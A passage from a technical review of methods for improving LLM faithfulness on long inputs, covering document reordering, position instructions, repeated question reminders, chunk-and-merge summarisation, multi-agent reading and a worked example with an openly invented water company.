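| Most relevant at both ends | A C E D B | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| AttnRank | Depends on the model | 44.72 | 34.72 |

Putting the most relevant document first was no better than shuffling. Putting it last, next to the question, improved results by 1.0 and 1.8 points. Placing the most relevant documents at both ends barely changed the results, perhaps because a list of five documents has few middle positions.

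### Matching the order to the model

AttnRank first measures which positions a particular model attends to most. The developer gives the model a few hundred sample inputs, each with the same number of documents followed by a question. For each position, the software averages the attention from the question's tokens to the document there, using the model's first attention layer. Yi and colleagues found that about 400 samples gave a stable profile, which the developer can reuse.

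The second step pairs the two rankings. The most relevant document goes to the position with the most attention, the next most relevant to the position with the second most, and so on. Suppose the five positions receive 30, 15, 10, 20 and 25 percent of the attention, and documents A to E are ranked from most to least relevant. Document A then goes first, B fifth, C fourth, D second and E third, so the model reads A D E C B.

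AttnRank beat random order by about 2 points on both question sets. A fairer comparison is with the simple rule of putting the most relevant document last, which AttnRank beat by 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The simple rule did better in four of the 20 combinations of model and question set. InternLM3-8B was the only model that did best on both sets with the most relevant document first, and for that model AttnRank scored about 1.3 points lower than that order.

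The profile may also depend on formatting. The models attended most to the first and last documents, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers removed the document labels, punctuation and capital letters. A developer who changes the prompt's layout should probably measure the profile again. Attention scores are unavailable for most closed models, so Yi and colleagues could not test AttnRank on those models.

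An older method, attention sorting, does not need relevance scores. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, had a model begin its answer, then moved the documents that received the most attention to the end. They repeated this up to five times before letting the model answer in full. At 30,000 tokens, this more than doubled the accuracy of the weaker models they tested, all of them small and based on Llama 2.

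### The costs of reordering

Reordering suits a list of separate search results much better than a contract or a novel. A clause that refers to "the deposit described above" makes less sense when the description comes later. Ravaut and colleagues shuffled only sets of separate documents because they expected shuffling to break the coherence of a single document. Faithfulness scores barely changed when Wan and colleagues rearranged the sections of scientific papers, but a judge that checks each summary sentence against one section at a time could miss events placed in the wrong order.

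Reordering also requires identifying the important documents in advance. A search system can rank documents by how well they match a question, but a request to summarise everything gives it nothing specific to match. In their reordering test, Wan and colleagues ranked the documents using human-written summaries, which a developer would not normally have.

Moving one document out of the middle of the input moves another into it. Reordering works well when one passage holds the answer, but it is less useful when the output should cover all the documents.

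A document order that suits one model can be wrong for its replacement. Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, gave several models the document containing the answer and four distractors that were relevant to the question. On real Google queries, Llama-2-7B scored about 12% lower with the answer last than with it first, while Mixtral scored about 7% higher. With random distractors, both differences were 2% or less. On HotpotQA questions, Llama-2-7B did best with the answer in the middle. The best order therefore depended on the model, the questions and the distractors, so a developer would need to recheck it after changing any of them.

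### Telling the model where to look

An instruction to focus on certain documents leaves their order unchanged. Wan and colleagues added a short instruction to GPT-4o's summarisation prompt to focus on the top, bottom or middle documents, then scored the summaries for faithfulness by position.

The paper concludes that the instructions worked for the top and bottom, but in its example, the instruction to focus on the top improved faithfulness to the *last* document on four of five datasets. This may be an error in the paper. If not, the instruction improved faithfulness at the opposite end from the one it named.

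Telling the model to focus on the middle raised faithfulness to the middle documents on two datasets, ArXiv and DiverseSumm. But on DiverseSumm, telling it to focus on the bottom raised faithfulness to the middle documents more, and on PubMed, telling it to focus on the top worked best for the middle. Wan and colleagues say that the model often failed to follow the instruction to focus on the middle. With about 100 inputs per dataset, some of these differences are probably noise, which would also explain why they are so inconsistent.

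Ravaut and colleagues tried a similar instruction, asking the models to pay attention to the middle section as well. They used 225 long sources, chosen so that none of the content used in the human summary came from the first 1,200 words. The table compares the models' summaries with the human ones by shared facts and by shared pairs of neighbouring words. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Shared facts: ordinary prompt | With instruction | Shared word pairs: ordinary prompt | With instruction |
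|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 12.81 | 12.41 | 10.96 | 10.70 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.94 | 13.10 | 11.07 | 10.82 |
| Xgen-7B | 12.50 | 12.23 | 8.92 | 9.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.35 | 9.96 | 7.16 | 6.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.40 | 15.07 | 12.33 | 12.17 |

Eight of the ten scores fell slightly. Xgen-7B had the largest gain, on word pairs, but lost slightly on shared facts. Ravaut and colleagues also traced where the words in Llama-2-13B's summaries came from and found that the instruction did not reduce the model's reliance on the opening. These scores measure coverage rather than faithfulness. All five models are old, and newer ones follow instructions better, so the same instruction might work now.

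"The middle" is also vague, because nothing in the text marks where it begins. An instruction that named a document by its title might be easier to follow, but neither study tested one.

### Repeating the question through the document

Agrawal, Gao and Gajek (2024), of Thomson Reuters, tested whether a model does better when the question is never far from the passage that answers it. In *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?*, they inserted a reminder of the question and instructions every 10,000 tokens in documents of up to 80,000 tokens. Their ordinary prompt already gave the question both before and after the document. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 on four sets of questions.

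With 80,000-token documents, the reminders raised average accuracy from 59% to 65% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 55% to 66% for Claude 2.1. The 16-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is for a method with two calls. The first call, with reminders, asks for the numbers of up to five relevant pages, and the second answers from those pages alone. At this length, the reminders account for about half of that gain.

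They helped most when the answer was in the interior of the document. One question set used medical abstracts too recent for either model to have seen in training. When the answer came 20,000 tokens into an 80,000-token document, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 46% to 84%. When it came at the very start, accuracy fell from 100% to 96%. Each figure is based on 50 questions, so that drop is only two questions and means little.

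Further tests on 40,000-token documents suggest that distance matters more than repetition. Putting all the reminders at the beginning was much less effective than spreading them out. A single reminder just before the relevant passage beat regular reminders on three of the four question sets, but a developer who already knew where that passage was would have little need for the method. Zhang and colleagues repeated the maths problem instead of the instructions, which also helped mainly when one copy was at the end.

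The results probably overstate how well reminders work when spaced 10,000 tokens apart. In three of the four sets, Agrawal and colleagues placed the answers at multiples of 10,000 tokens, so a reminder fell close to each answer, whereas answers in real documents can be anywhere. The reminders added only about 1% to the input length, so a developer could try them at little cost, but both models tested are now several generations old.

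### What developers recommend

For inputs of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide that covers Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt and the question, instructions and examples below them. Anthropic reports that this improves performance across all its models. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, quoted earlier Anthropic advice that putting the question at the end could improve response quality by up to 30% in its tests. Anthropic's advice doesn't address which document should come first.

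With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, OpenAI got the best results by putting instructions both before and after the documents, according to *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts*, a guide on anakin.ai. For developers who wanted to give the instructions only once, OpenAI recommended putting them before the documents. So the two companies gave opposite advice on where to put a single set of instructions.

Either could be right for its own models. Document tokens can attend to a question only if it comes before them, but a question after them is closer to the answer. Putting the question in both places provides both benefits and adds only a few tokens, unless the instructions are long.

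Such advice becomes outdated quickly. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise, which could apply to reminders written for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic tells developers to retest any technique it describes for one model before using it on another.

Anthropic also suggests asking the model to quote the relevant parts of a long document before it starts the task. This puts the important text close to the answer, wherever it was in the source. The effect is similar to moving documents to the end, but the source stays in order and no relevance scores are needed. Readers can also search the source for each quote. The model can still overlook a passage when it chooses the quotes, so the method may not fix poor access to the middle of the document.

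Reasoning mode might work similarly, since the model can restate and compare passages before it answers. It flattened the lookup curves of two DeepSeek models. Developers can't turn it off in Claude Fable 5.2, although the model decides how much reasoning each request needs.

### Better answers and more faithful summaries

The studies of AttnRank, attention sorting and repeated instructions all measured whether answers were correct, but none checked the rest of the response against the source. Correct answers are better evidence of faithfulness in some of these studies than in others. Peysakhovich and Lerer asked about invented people, so correct answers had to come from the documents. The same was true for the recent medical abstracts, on which regular reminders raised accuracy at 80,000 tokens by 11 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 13 for Claude 2.1. AttnRank's questions were about real Wikipedia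 articles, so a model could have answered some of them from memory.

These gains probably reduce unfaithful answers when the task demands an answer. For summaries, only Wan and colleagues have directly tested reordering or instructions about where to look, and neither made GPT-4o reliably more faithful. Quoting first seems the most promising option for faithfulness, but the case for it rests on Anthropic's advice and how the method works, not a published comparison of faithfulness scores.

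A developer could run that comparison on a small scale by having the model summarise the same 50 documents with and without quoting first. A person would then check every claim against the source without knowing which version the claim came from. Counting the facts in each summary would also show whether any gain in faithfulness came from saying less.

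## Splitting the source and generating in several passes

A developer can also cut the source into chunks, run the model on each and combine the results. This puts every passage near the start of some input, which should help if models report openings most faithfully. In tests on summaries, this approach reduced errors late in the long outputs of one small model, but with GPT-4o on fairly short sources, every method of this type produced less faithful summaries than a single call.

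### Three ways to combine several calls

Hierarchical merging has three steps:

1. Cut the source into chunks, usually of a fixed length.
2. Summarise each chunk in its own call.
3. Join the chunk summaries and have the model summarise them. If they don't fit into one call, merge them in groups and repeat until one summary remains.

Incremental updating carries one summary through the source:

1. Summarise the first chunk.
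2. Give the model that summary and the second chunk, and ask for an updated summary.
3. Continue to the last chunk. The last update is the final summary.

Ravaut and colleagues write both methods as equations. Here xᵢ is a chunk, yᵢ is the summary from step i, k is the number of chunks, y is the final summary and LLM is a call to the model:

hierarchical merging: yᵢ = LLM(xᵢ) for each chunk, then y = LLM(y₁, …, yₖ)

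incremental updating: yᵢ = LLM(yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), starting from an empty y₀, then y = yₖ

Summarizing a 9,000-word report in 1,500-word chunks takes seven calls with merging and six with updating. Merging can summarize the six chunks in parallel, whereas each update has to wait for the previous one. Both methods should need less computation than a single call, because attention computation grows with the square of the input's length. By Ravaut and colleagues' estimate, the computation for this report would fall to about a sixth.

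The third method is for sets of separate documents. The model summarises the set once for every possible order of the documents, then combines all the summaries. The inputs are no shorter, but each document appears equally often in every position. Five documents have 120 orders, and each document is in each position in 24 of them, so the model can still pick up a fact that it misses when the document is in the middle. Ten documents would require about 3.6 million summaries, which is impractical.

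Wan and colleagues report that they used all 120 orders of the five documents. However, their ordinary GPT-4o summaries cost about $15 and all the alternative methods together cost about $97, which seems too little for 120 readings of every input, so they may have used only some of the orders. Rotating the list so that each document appears once in each position would need only five calls, plus one to combine the results.

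### What splitting can gain and lose

Whether splitting reduces errors depends on how errors grow with length. Suppose a model makes 16 errors when it reads 40,000 tokens in one call. If errors grow with the square of the length, it makes one error in each of four 10,000-token chunks, for a total of four. If errors are proportional to length, it makes four in each chunk, and the total is still 16. Any errors in merging the outputs add to these totals.

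Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, describe three sources of loss:

- Task loss comes from links between chunks, which even a perfect merger could not restore from the notes on each chunk.
- Model loss comes from the mistakes the model makes inside the chunks.
- Aggregator loss comes from mistakes in combining the notes.

Splitting the source, reading the parts and merging the results can each lower the score. The loss at each step is measured as the share of the score that remains, and these shares multiply. If splitting keeps 95%, reading 90% and merging 98%, the system keeps about 84% of the ideal score.

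One of Xu and colleagues' tasks, finding the second-smallest number in a long list, shows how task loss arises. Suppose one chunk holds 4, 9 and 12 and the other holds 6, 7 and 15. The answer is 6. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the merger receives 9 and 7 and can't recover the answer. If each call returns the two smallest numbers in its chunk, the merger receives 4, 9, 6 and 7 and can find the answer. Xu and colleagues use another model as a planner, which rewrites the instructions for each chunk so that the calls return what the merger needs.

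There is no such simple rule for summaries. If page 3 of a report states that all amounts are in thousands of dollars, a call given only page 30 may report a revenue figure of 450 as $450 instead of $450,000. Its summary agrees with the chunk but not with the report, and the merging step cannot detect the error.

Merging can also compound errors. Suppose 97% of the statements in five chunk summaries are faithful, and each round of merging corrupts 2% of the faithful ones. Merging two summaries at a time takes three rounds, going from five to three to two to one, and leaves about 91% of the statements faithful. Merging all five in a single round would leave about 95%. This assumes that merging never drops or repairs a false statement, but a model that sees only the summaries has little basis for repairing one.

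Xu and colleagues prove that beyond some length, splitting the input beats processing it in one call if two conditions hold. The single model's loss must grow faster than in proportion to length, and the loss per chunk must stay below a fixed limit. The conclusion follows almost directly from these conditions, so its usefulness depends on whether they hold. The first can't hold indefinitely on a test with a minimum score, since a model that guesses on four-option questions still averages 25% however long the input. It could hold over the lengths that matter in practice, though, and most of the models Xu and colleagues tested lost accuracy quickly on a lookup task once inputs passed tens of thousands of tokens.

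They also report that weaker models reading chunks often beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. But their planner could revise its prompts after checking them on validation examples, so part of the gain may come from better instructions.

### Three tests on summaries

Ravaut and colleagues compared both chunking methods with a single call on the 225 long sources whose key content came late. They used chunks of 1,500 words (about 2,000 tokens). The table gives scores based on the pairs of neighbouring words shared with a human summary.

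| Model | Context window, tokens | One call | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,000 | 10.96 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| Xgen-7B | 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 8,000 | 7.16 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,000 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

Mistral-7B gained the most from merging, and GPT-3.5 did best with one call. On shared facts, which is closer to a measure of coverage, Mistral's gain was smaller, from 10.35 to 11.15, and the other three open models changed by a point or less.

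The results also varied with the type of source. On the two sets of scientific papers, merging raised the word-pair scores of all four open models by 1.1 to 4.2 points and lowered GPT-3.5's by 3.4 and 2.5. On news, it lowered the scores of the two Llama models by more than 3 points each. The paper concludes that both methods seem to harm summaries outside science, but incremental updating raised the word-pair scores of all five models on government reports, by 2.3 to 7.0 points. Shared facts on those reports rose for two of the open models and fell for the other two. Each type of source had only 25 or 50 examples.

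Splitting may suit scientific papers simply because they are too long for the model to read in one call. The arXiv papers in this test averaged about 10,800 tokens, so a single call to Llama-2 would have missed more than half of a typical one, including the conclusion. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that splitting suits these papers because they have clear sections, but that seems doubtful, since the chunks were 1,500 words long regardless of where the sections began.

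Wan and colleagues tested all three methods with GPT-4o, and each produced less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt on every dataset. Incremental updating also left gaps in the position curves for ArXiv, PubMed and DiverseSumm, apparently because no summary sentence came from some of the middle documents. The model tended either to keep the existing summary, which favoured the first document, or to rewrite it around the newest document, which favoured the last.

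The prompt probably encouraged this. For scientific papers, it limited each update to six sentences, so the model could add a new section only by cutting or condensing earlier material. Wan and colleagues adapted their prompts from *BooookScore*, a 2024 study of book summaries, and acknowledge that they did not tune them rigorously.

Yang and colleagues used the hierarchical method from *BooookScore* too, but found that it helped. They compared it with three other remedies for the decline in faithfulness at the end of long outputs. The sources were 7,000-token Wikipedia texts, and the model was Llama-3.1-8B, which summarised chunks of 2,048 tokens and then merged the results. The other remedies were:

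- MInference, which speeds up long inputs by computing only part of the attention.
- LongWriter, a version of the model with further training on long outputs.
- AdaCAD, which adjusts the choice of each token to resolve conflicts between the source and what the model learned in training.

The table shows faithfulness scores out of 100 for each fifth of the summary, and the drop from the first four fifths to the last fifth.

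| Method | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Drop | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 74 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 64 | 10.3 | 72.2 |
| Chunk and merge | 73 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 75 | 2.0 | 76.6 |
| MInference | 77 | 78 | 78 | 71 | 69 | 7.0 | 74.6 |
| LongWriter | 85 | 77 | 81 | 63 | 70 | 6.5 | 75.2 |
| AdaCAD | 79 | 82 | 77 | 81 | 64 | 15.8 | 76.6 |

Merging nearly removed the drop and raised the last fifth's score by 11 points. But the drop alone is a poor way to rank the methods. AdaCAD improved the first four fifths and left the last unchanged, so it had the largest drop but the same average as merging. LongWriter's summaries of these sources averaged about 3,300 words, four times as long as the ordinary model's, so its last fifth came much later in the output.

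Merging's 4.4-point gain in the average is less certain than its smaller drop. Another table in the paper reports an average of 75.0, not 72.2, for the same model using one call on 7,000-token Wikipedia texts. The drop in that table is 10.0, close to the 10.3 here.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that splitting helps weak models, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gained from it while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did not. Ravaut and colleagues' other results support this for Mistral. When they gave it more of each arXiv paper and government report, its scores fell once the input passed about 4,000 tokens. Chunks of 2,000 tokens kept the input in the range where Mistral worked best.

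However, the stronger models also had larger windows. Ravaut and colleagues' sources averaged about 11,300 tokens, so only GPT-3.5 could read a typical one in a single call. For the other models, splitting changed both how much of the source they saw and how they read it. Wan and colleagues' longest inputs, at about 10,000 tokens, filled roughly 8% of GPT-4o's window. When a model can easily read a short source whole, splitting has little benefit and still loses links between parts of the source and introduces merging errors.

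Output length may also matter. Wan and colleagues asked for summaries of 5 to 10 sentences on most datasets, whereas the ordinary model in Yang and colleagues' test wrote about 830 words on average. Merging may help most with long outputs, because the model writes the final version from a few partial summaries that are much shorter than the source. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues did not report the same comparison for short summaries.

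The three studies also measured different things. Ravaut and colleagues scored how closely the output matched human summaries, which is a weak measure of faithfulness. Wan and colleagues' measure counts a sentence as an error if it combines two documents, even correctly. Merged summaries probably contain more such sentences, because merging requires the model to combine information. Yang and colleagues checked atomic facts one at a time, so "The mill opened in 1902 and closed in 1967" would pass even if its two dates came from different parts of the source. Part of the disagreement between the last two studies may therefore come from the scoring. Rescoring Wan and colleagues' merged summaries fact by fact would show how much of it does.

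### Merging with source passages attached

If merging goes wrong because the model doing it has no access to the source, supplying some of the source should help. Ou and Lapata (2025) tested this in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using 151 sets of US court documents, averaging about 156,000 tokens, and 194 books published after 2022, averaging about 133,000. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and chunks of 8,000 tokens.

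Their system selects source passages for each chunk in one of three ways. A small model trained for the purpose picks out key sentences, a word-matching search finds the passages closest to the chunk summary, or the summarising model cites passages as it writes. The merger then receives these passages either alongside the chunk summaries or instead of them. In later rounds the system selects from the same passages, so the selected text always comes from the original source.

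The next table shows the 70-billion-parameter model's results on books. Source agreement is AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports the summary. Shared facts is a score that combines the share of the model summary's facts that appear in a human summary with the share of the human summary's facts that appear in the model's summary. For the last column, the researchers checked every claim in the summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*.

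| Method | Source agreement | Shared facts | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 57.9 | 35.2 | 60.0% |
| Plain merging | 57.8 | 42.2 | 59.1% |
| Merging with citations | 59.2 | 38.8 | 60.0% |
| Key sentences alongside summaries | 58.5 | 45.6 | 72.7% |
| Key sentences instead of summaries | 59.7 | 23.5 | 48.8% |

Plain merging covered more of what human summarisers chose than a single call did, but it was no more faithful on either measure. Part of the gain in coverage comes from reading more of the book, since the single call could take in only the first 128,000 tokens. Adding key sentences alongside the summaries raised the share of correct claims by 13.6 points, but this may be a difference of only three claims, since the percentages are consistent with summaries of 22 claims each.

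Replacing the chunk summaries with key sentences gave the highest source agreement in the table but the fewest correct claims. Ou and Lapata found that these summaries focused on side details such as casual dialogue, and suggest that disconnected passages confuse the model during merging. An automatic judge can easily find support for a small detail, so such summaries may score well. This is a reason to distrust rankings of merging methods based only on source agreement, though the hand check covered only one book. Ou and Lapata cite an estimate of $200 to $250 per book for human checking, which covers ten hours of work after the annotator has read the book.

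A larger merging input only partly solved the problem. When passages from the word-matching search replaced the summaries, increasing the merger's input limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the 8-billion-parameter model's shared-facts score on books from 23.3 to 27.9. When the merger read the same passages alongside the summaries, the model scored 38.4 with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

The study also tests the effect of model strength more cleanly, because both sizes of Llama 3.1 have the same context window. Compared with one call, plain merging lowered the smaller model's source agreement by 6.4 points on court documents and 4.9 on books. The larger model lost 1.3 and 0.1. A second automatic measure, SummaC, showed almost no difference between the methods for either model. These results don't support the idea that splitting mainly helps weak models, since the smaller model lost more source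 agreement. A weak model reads short chunks better than long texts, but it also merges poorly.

### Chunk size and missing facts

Extraction tasks, which ask for every fact in a passage, seem to need much smaller chunks than summaries do. *ATOM* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4 on increasingly long passages, made by joining the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about COVID-19. It measured recall, the share of the facts on a reference list that a model found.

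Recall fell as the passages grew, except that Claude Sonnet 4 kept finding the facts when it only had to list them. Its recall did fall on a harder task, which was to turn the text into records of who did what, to whom, from when and until when. Lairgi and colleagues chose chunks of under 400 tokens, about 300 words, because recall on the listing task stayed above 80% at that length.

This test doesn't show a position effect. The researchers did not report where in the passage the missed facts were, and the instructions alone took about 1,400 tokens, so even the first paragraph was never at the start of the input. Longer passages also require longer lists, and a model may stop listing too soon. The reference list could also favour Claude Sonnet 4, which drafted it before people corrected it.

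In a second test, GPT-4.1 wrote the records either directly from a paragraph or from the same paragraph broken into short, self-contained statements. Splitting the paragraph raised recall from 40.5% to 72.0%, but precision, the share of records that were correct, fell from 66.7% to 57.2%. For every 100 facts on the reference list, the model produced about 32 more correct records and about 34 more wrong ones. Lairgi and colleagues explain that breaking up a paragraph forces the model to spell out things the text only implies, and some of these are plausible inferences that the text doesn't state.

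The statements also made the output more repeatable. When the researchers ran the same request twice, the share of all distinct records that appeared in both runs was 55% with statements and 21% with paragraphs.

The best chunk size thus depends on the task, and the studies above used sizes from under 400 tokens to 8,000. Xu and colleagues propose a way to choose one with few runs. The developer tests each candidate size on a few randomly chosen documents, then uses the size with the best average score for the rest. Testing five sizes on ten documents takes 50 runs, compared with 5,000 for a full collection of 1,000 documents. The method works if scores rise to one clear peak and then fall. When the differences are as small as those in the summary tests, a developer using ten documents would often choose the wrong size.

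### Agents that read a document in parts

Other systems assign the chunks to agents, separate instances of a model that keep notes and exchange them. Chain of Agents resembles incremental updating. Each agent reads one chunk, adds to the notes from the previous agent and passes them on, and a manager writes the answer. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Tree of Agents*, combine splitting with reading in several orders:

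1. The system cuts the document into one chunk per agent, usually five. Each agent records evidence and a provisional answer from its own chunk.
2. The agents read one another's notes and choose which other chunks to read. Each agent reads its chosen chunks in every possible order, updating its notes after each chunk.
3. Each agent answers from the longest sequence it completed, and a majority vote decides.

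An agent that needs all four other chunks can read them in 24 orders, and trying every order takes 96 chunk readings. Many orders begin the same way, so the system stores the notes from each shared beginning, which reduces the total to 64 readings. It also abandons an order when a chunk turns out to be useless.

The researchers tested the system on four-option questions about detective stories (DetectiveQA, about 100,000 tokens each) and novels (NovelQA, over 200,000). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each set, averaged over three runs.

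| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: DetectiveQA | NovelQA | DeepSeek-V3: DetectiveQA | NovelQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Agents | 25.3 | 26.3 | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| One agent, chunk after chunk | 40.0 | 25.7 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Separate agents, majority vote | 33.0 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| Tree of Agents | 54.3 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 47.3 |

With a single call, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and 48.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.7% and 45.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model with Tree of Agents came close to these much larger models. But the researchers did not give Llama or DeepSeek the whole document in one call, so we can't tell from this test whether splitting helped either of them. Most of the detective stories would probably have fitted in Llama-3.1-8B's window of 128,000 tokens.

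The comparison with Chain of Agents also depends on chunk size. The table uses Chain of Agents' default chunks of about 4,000 tokens, which was its worst setting. With Llama and 16,000-token chunks, it scored 45.0% on DetectiveQA and 41.0% on NovelQA, which cuts Tree of Agents' lead from 29 points to 9 on DetectiveQA and from 19 to 4 on NovelQA. Its scores fell again at 32,000 tokens. Tree of Agents' results also varied with the number of agents. On NovelQA it scored 25.0% with three agents, 45.0% with five and 28.0% with seven. Since only one of these settings did well, and on only 100 questions, it may not carry over to other documents.

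On a planted-fact test with texts of up to 128,000 tokens, Tree of Agents' scores did not drop when the fact was in the middle, while those of the one-agent and majority-vote methods did. This is the most direct sign that reading in several orders can even out position effects. GPT-4o graded the answers, giving Tree of Agents an average of 9.38 out of 10 with one planted fact and 7.77 with two.

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, a difference that matters more for faithfulness than accuracy does. The next table divides the NovelQA answers into three groups.

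| System | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Agents, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 4.3 | 50.7 |
| Tree of Agents, DeepSeek-V3 | 47.3 | 12.0 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, one call | 48.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one call | 45.7 | 7.0 | 47.3 |

Yu and colleagues treat a low rate of declining to answer as a sign that their system avoids hallucinated answers. But the small model was about as accurate as GPT-4o and wrong twice as often, which suggests the opposite for that model. GPT-4o may have declined more often partly because most of these novels don't fit in its context window. The voting rule probably contributes to the small model's errors because it ignores agents that found no answer. If four agents find nothing and the fifth guesses, the system returns the guess.

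## Choosing between one pass and several, with a worked example

Published comparisons of single-call and multi-call summaries disagree, and most of them tested models that have since been replaced. A developer choosing between one call and several therefore needs measurements from the model and documents they will use. One workable procedure is to measure the position effect, calculate how reliable the merging has to be, and only then design the calls.

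Suppose a developer wants a 900-word summary of the annual report of Northmere Water. The company and all its figures are invented. The report has twelve sections and about 60,000 tokens (45,000 words), which fits in the model's context window.

### Step 1: measure the position effect

The developer invents short facts in the style of the report, such as "The Harle Lane pumping station closed for 11 days in March, at a cost of £4 million", and inserts them at chosen places. A model can't know these facts from training. Each fact should be important enough for a summary to mention and should appear near similar ones, such as closures of other stations, because nearby similar facts caused the largest position effects in earlier tests. Moving real sections instead would keep the text more natural, but it works only for sections that don't refer to one another.

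Three copies of the report contain the same twelve invented facts, four in each third. The facts are rotated so that each one appears in a different third of each copy. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least one position away from the ends and publishing the score for each position, since an average can hide a sharp drop in the middle. They also advise recording the provider, temperature and random seed so that a developer can repeat the test when the model changes.

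The developer marks each fact as correct, wrong or missing. They compare the summary's claim only with the paragraph that contains the fact, because a scorer that reads the whole report could have its own position bias. Faithfulness is the number of correct claims divided by the total number of correct and wrong claims, so missing facts lower only coverage.

Detecting a 5-point difference takes more trials than most published tests use. With different facts at each position, the number needed per position is roughly:

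n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If faithfulness is 90% at the start and 85% in the middle, a test needs about 680 facts at each position to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same facts at both positions cuts the number to about 310, provided that only a tenth of them are correct at one position and wrong at the other.

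McNemar's test suits this design because it uses only the facts whose verdict changed. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used it to compare versions of the same answers in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Suppose the verdict changed for 31 of 312 facts, with 23 correct only at the start and 8 correct only in the middle. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 100 tests.

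The 312 facts make 26 sets of twelve, which take 78 calls and about 4.7 million input tokens. That is a minimum, because facts in the same call are not fully independent and the comparison can use only facts that appear in both summaries. If each summary mentions half the facts, chosen independently, the developer needs about 1,250 facts. Detecting only differences of 10 points or more would cut the number needed by about two thirds, and smaller differences often don't affect the decision.

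### Step 2: calculate what merging must preserve

Suppose one pass is 0.94 faithful for the first third of the report, 0.86 for the middle and 0.92 for the last, an average of 0.907. When the model summarises 10,000-token chunks separately, the chunk summaries are 0.95 faithful. Splitting breaks even if merging preserves this share of the faithful statements:

share to preserve = one-pass faithfulness / chunk faithfulness = 0.907 / 0.95 = 95.4%

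With two levels of merging, the preserved shares multiply, so each level has to preserve 97.7%, the square root of 95.4%. The table compares this case with a much deeper dip in the middle.

| Dip | First third | Middle | Last third | Average | One merge must preserve | Each of two merges must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.907 | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Deep | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.790 | 83.2% | 91.2% |

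To measure the preserved share, the developer takes statements from the chunk summaries that are known to be correct, merges them and checks what share of those that reach the final summary are still correct. With 200 statements and a result near 95%, the margin of error is about 3 points, which is small enough to show that the preserved share exceeds 83.2% but not whether it exceeds 95.4%. In the shallow case, the two methods are too close to separate with a reasonable number of statements, so the developer might as well use the simpler one.

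The calculation assumes that:

- the summary draws equally on each third of the report;
- every chunk is equally easy to summarise;
- merging never repairs a false statement;
- no statement depends on two chunks.

If the last assumption fails and splitting corrupts another 2% of statements, merging has to preserve 97.4% in the shallow case.

Metropolitansky and Larson's (2025) system, VeriTrail, looks for where errors enter by tracing each claim in a final summary back through the intermediate summaries to the source. In book summaries made by hierarchical merging, it attributed 20% of the errors it found to the first round of summaries, 47% to the next round and 32% to the final summary. Most errors therefore seem to arise after the first round, which is a reason to merge in one round where possible. These percentages are based on a few dozen distinct errors and depend on VeriTrail having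 located each one correctly.

Coverage can change the choice between one pass and several. Suppose the Northmere report contains 120 important facts, 40 in each third. A one-pass summary includes 24 from the first third, 12 from the middle and 20 from the last, or 56 in total. The merged summary includes 22 from each third, or 66 in total, but merging preserves 94% of the faithful statements, slightly less than the break-even share.

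| | Facts mentioned | Correct | Wrong | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 56 | 51 | 5 | 91.6% |
| Split and merge | 66 | 59 | 7 | 89.3% |

One pass scores 91.6% here, compared with 90.7% for splitting, because it leaves out much of the middle of the source, where it makes the most mistakes. Splitting adds eight correct facts and two errors. An auditor looking for every pumping station failure would probably prefer the merged summary, while a press officer who will quote the summary would prefer one pass.

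### Step 3: set up the calls

Cutting at section breaks keeps related statements together, so Northmere's twelve sections would become six chunks of two sections each. Wan and colleagues found that a faithfulness judge was 3.7 points more accurate when it read documents or sections one at a time than when it read fixed-length chunks, though they measured this for checking summaries rather than writing them.

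Sampling a few documents to choose the chunk size worked well when Xu and colleagues tested it on question answering and summarisation with three models. Sampling ten documents per size identified the best size in five of six cases and came within 0.01 of the best score in the sixth. Sampling three identified the best size in only one case.

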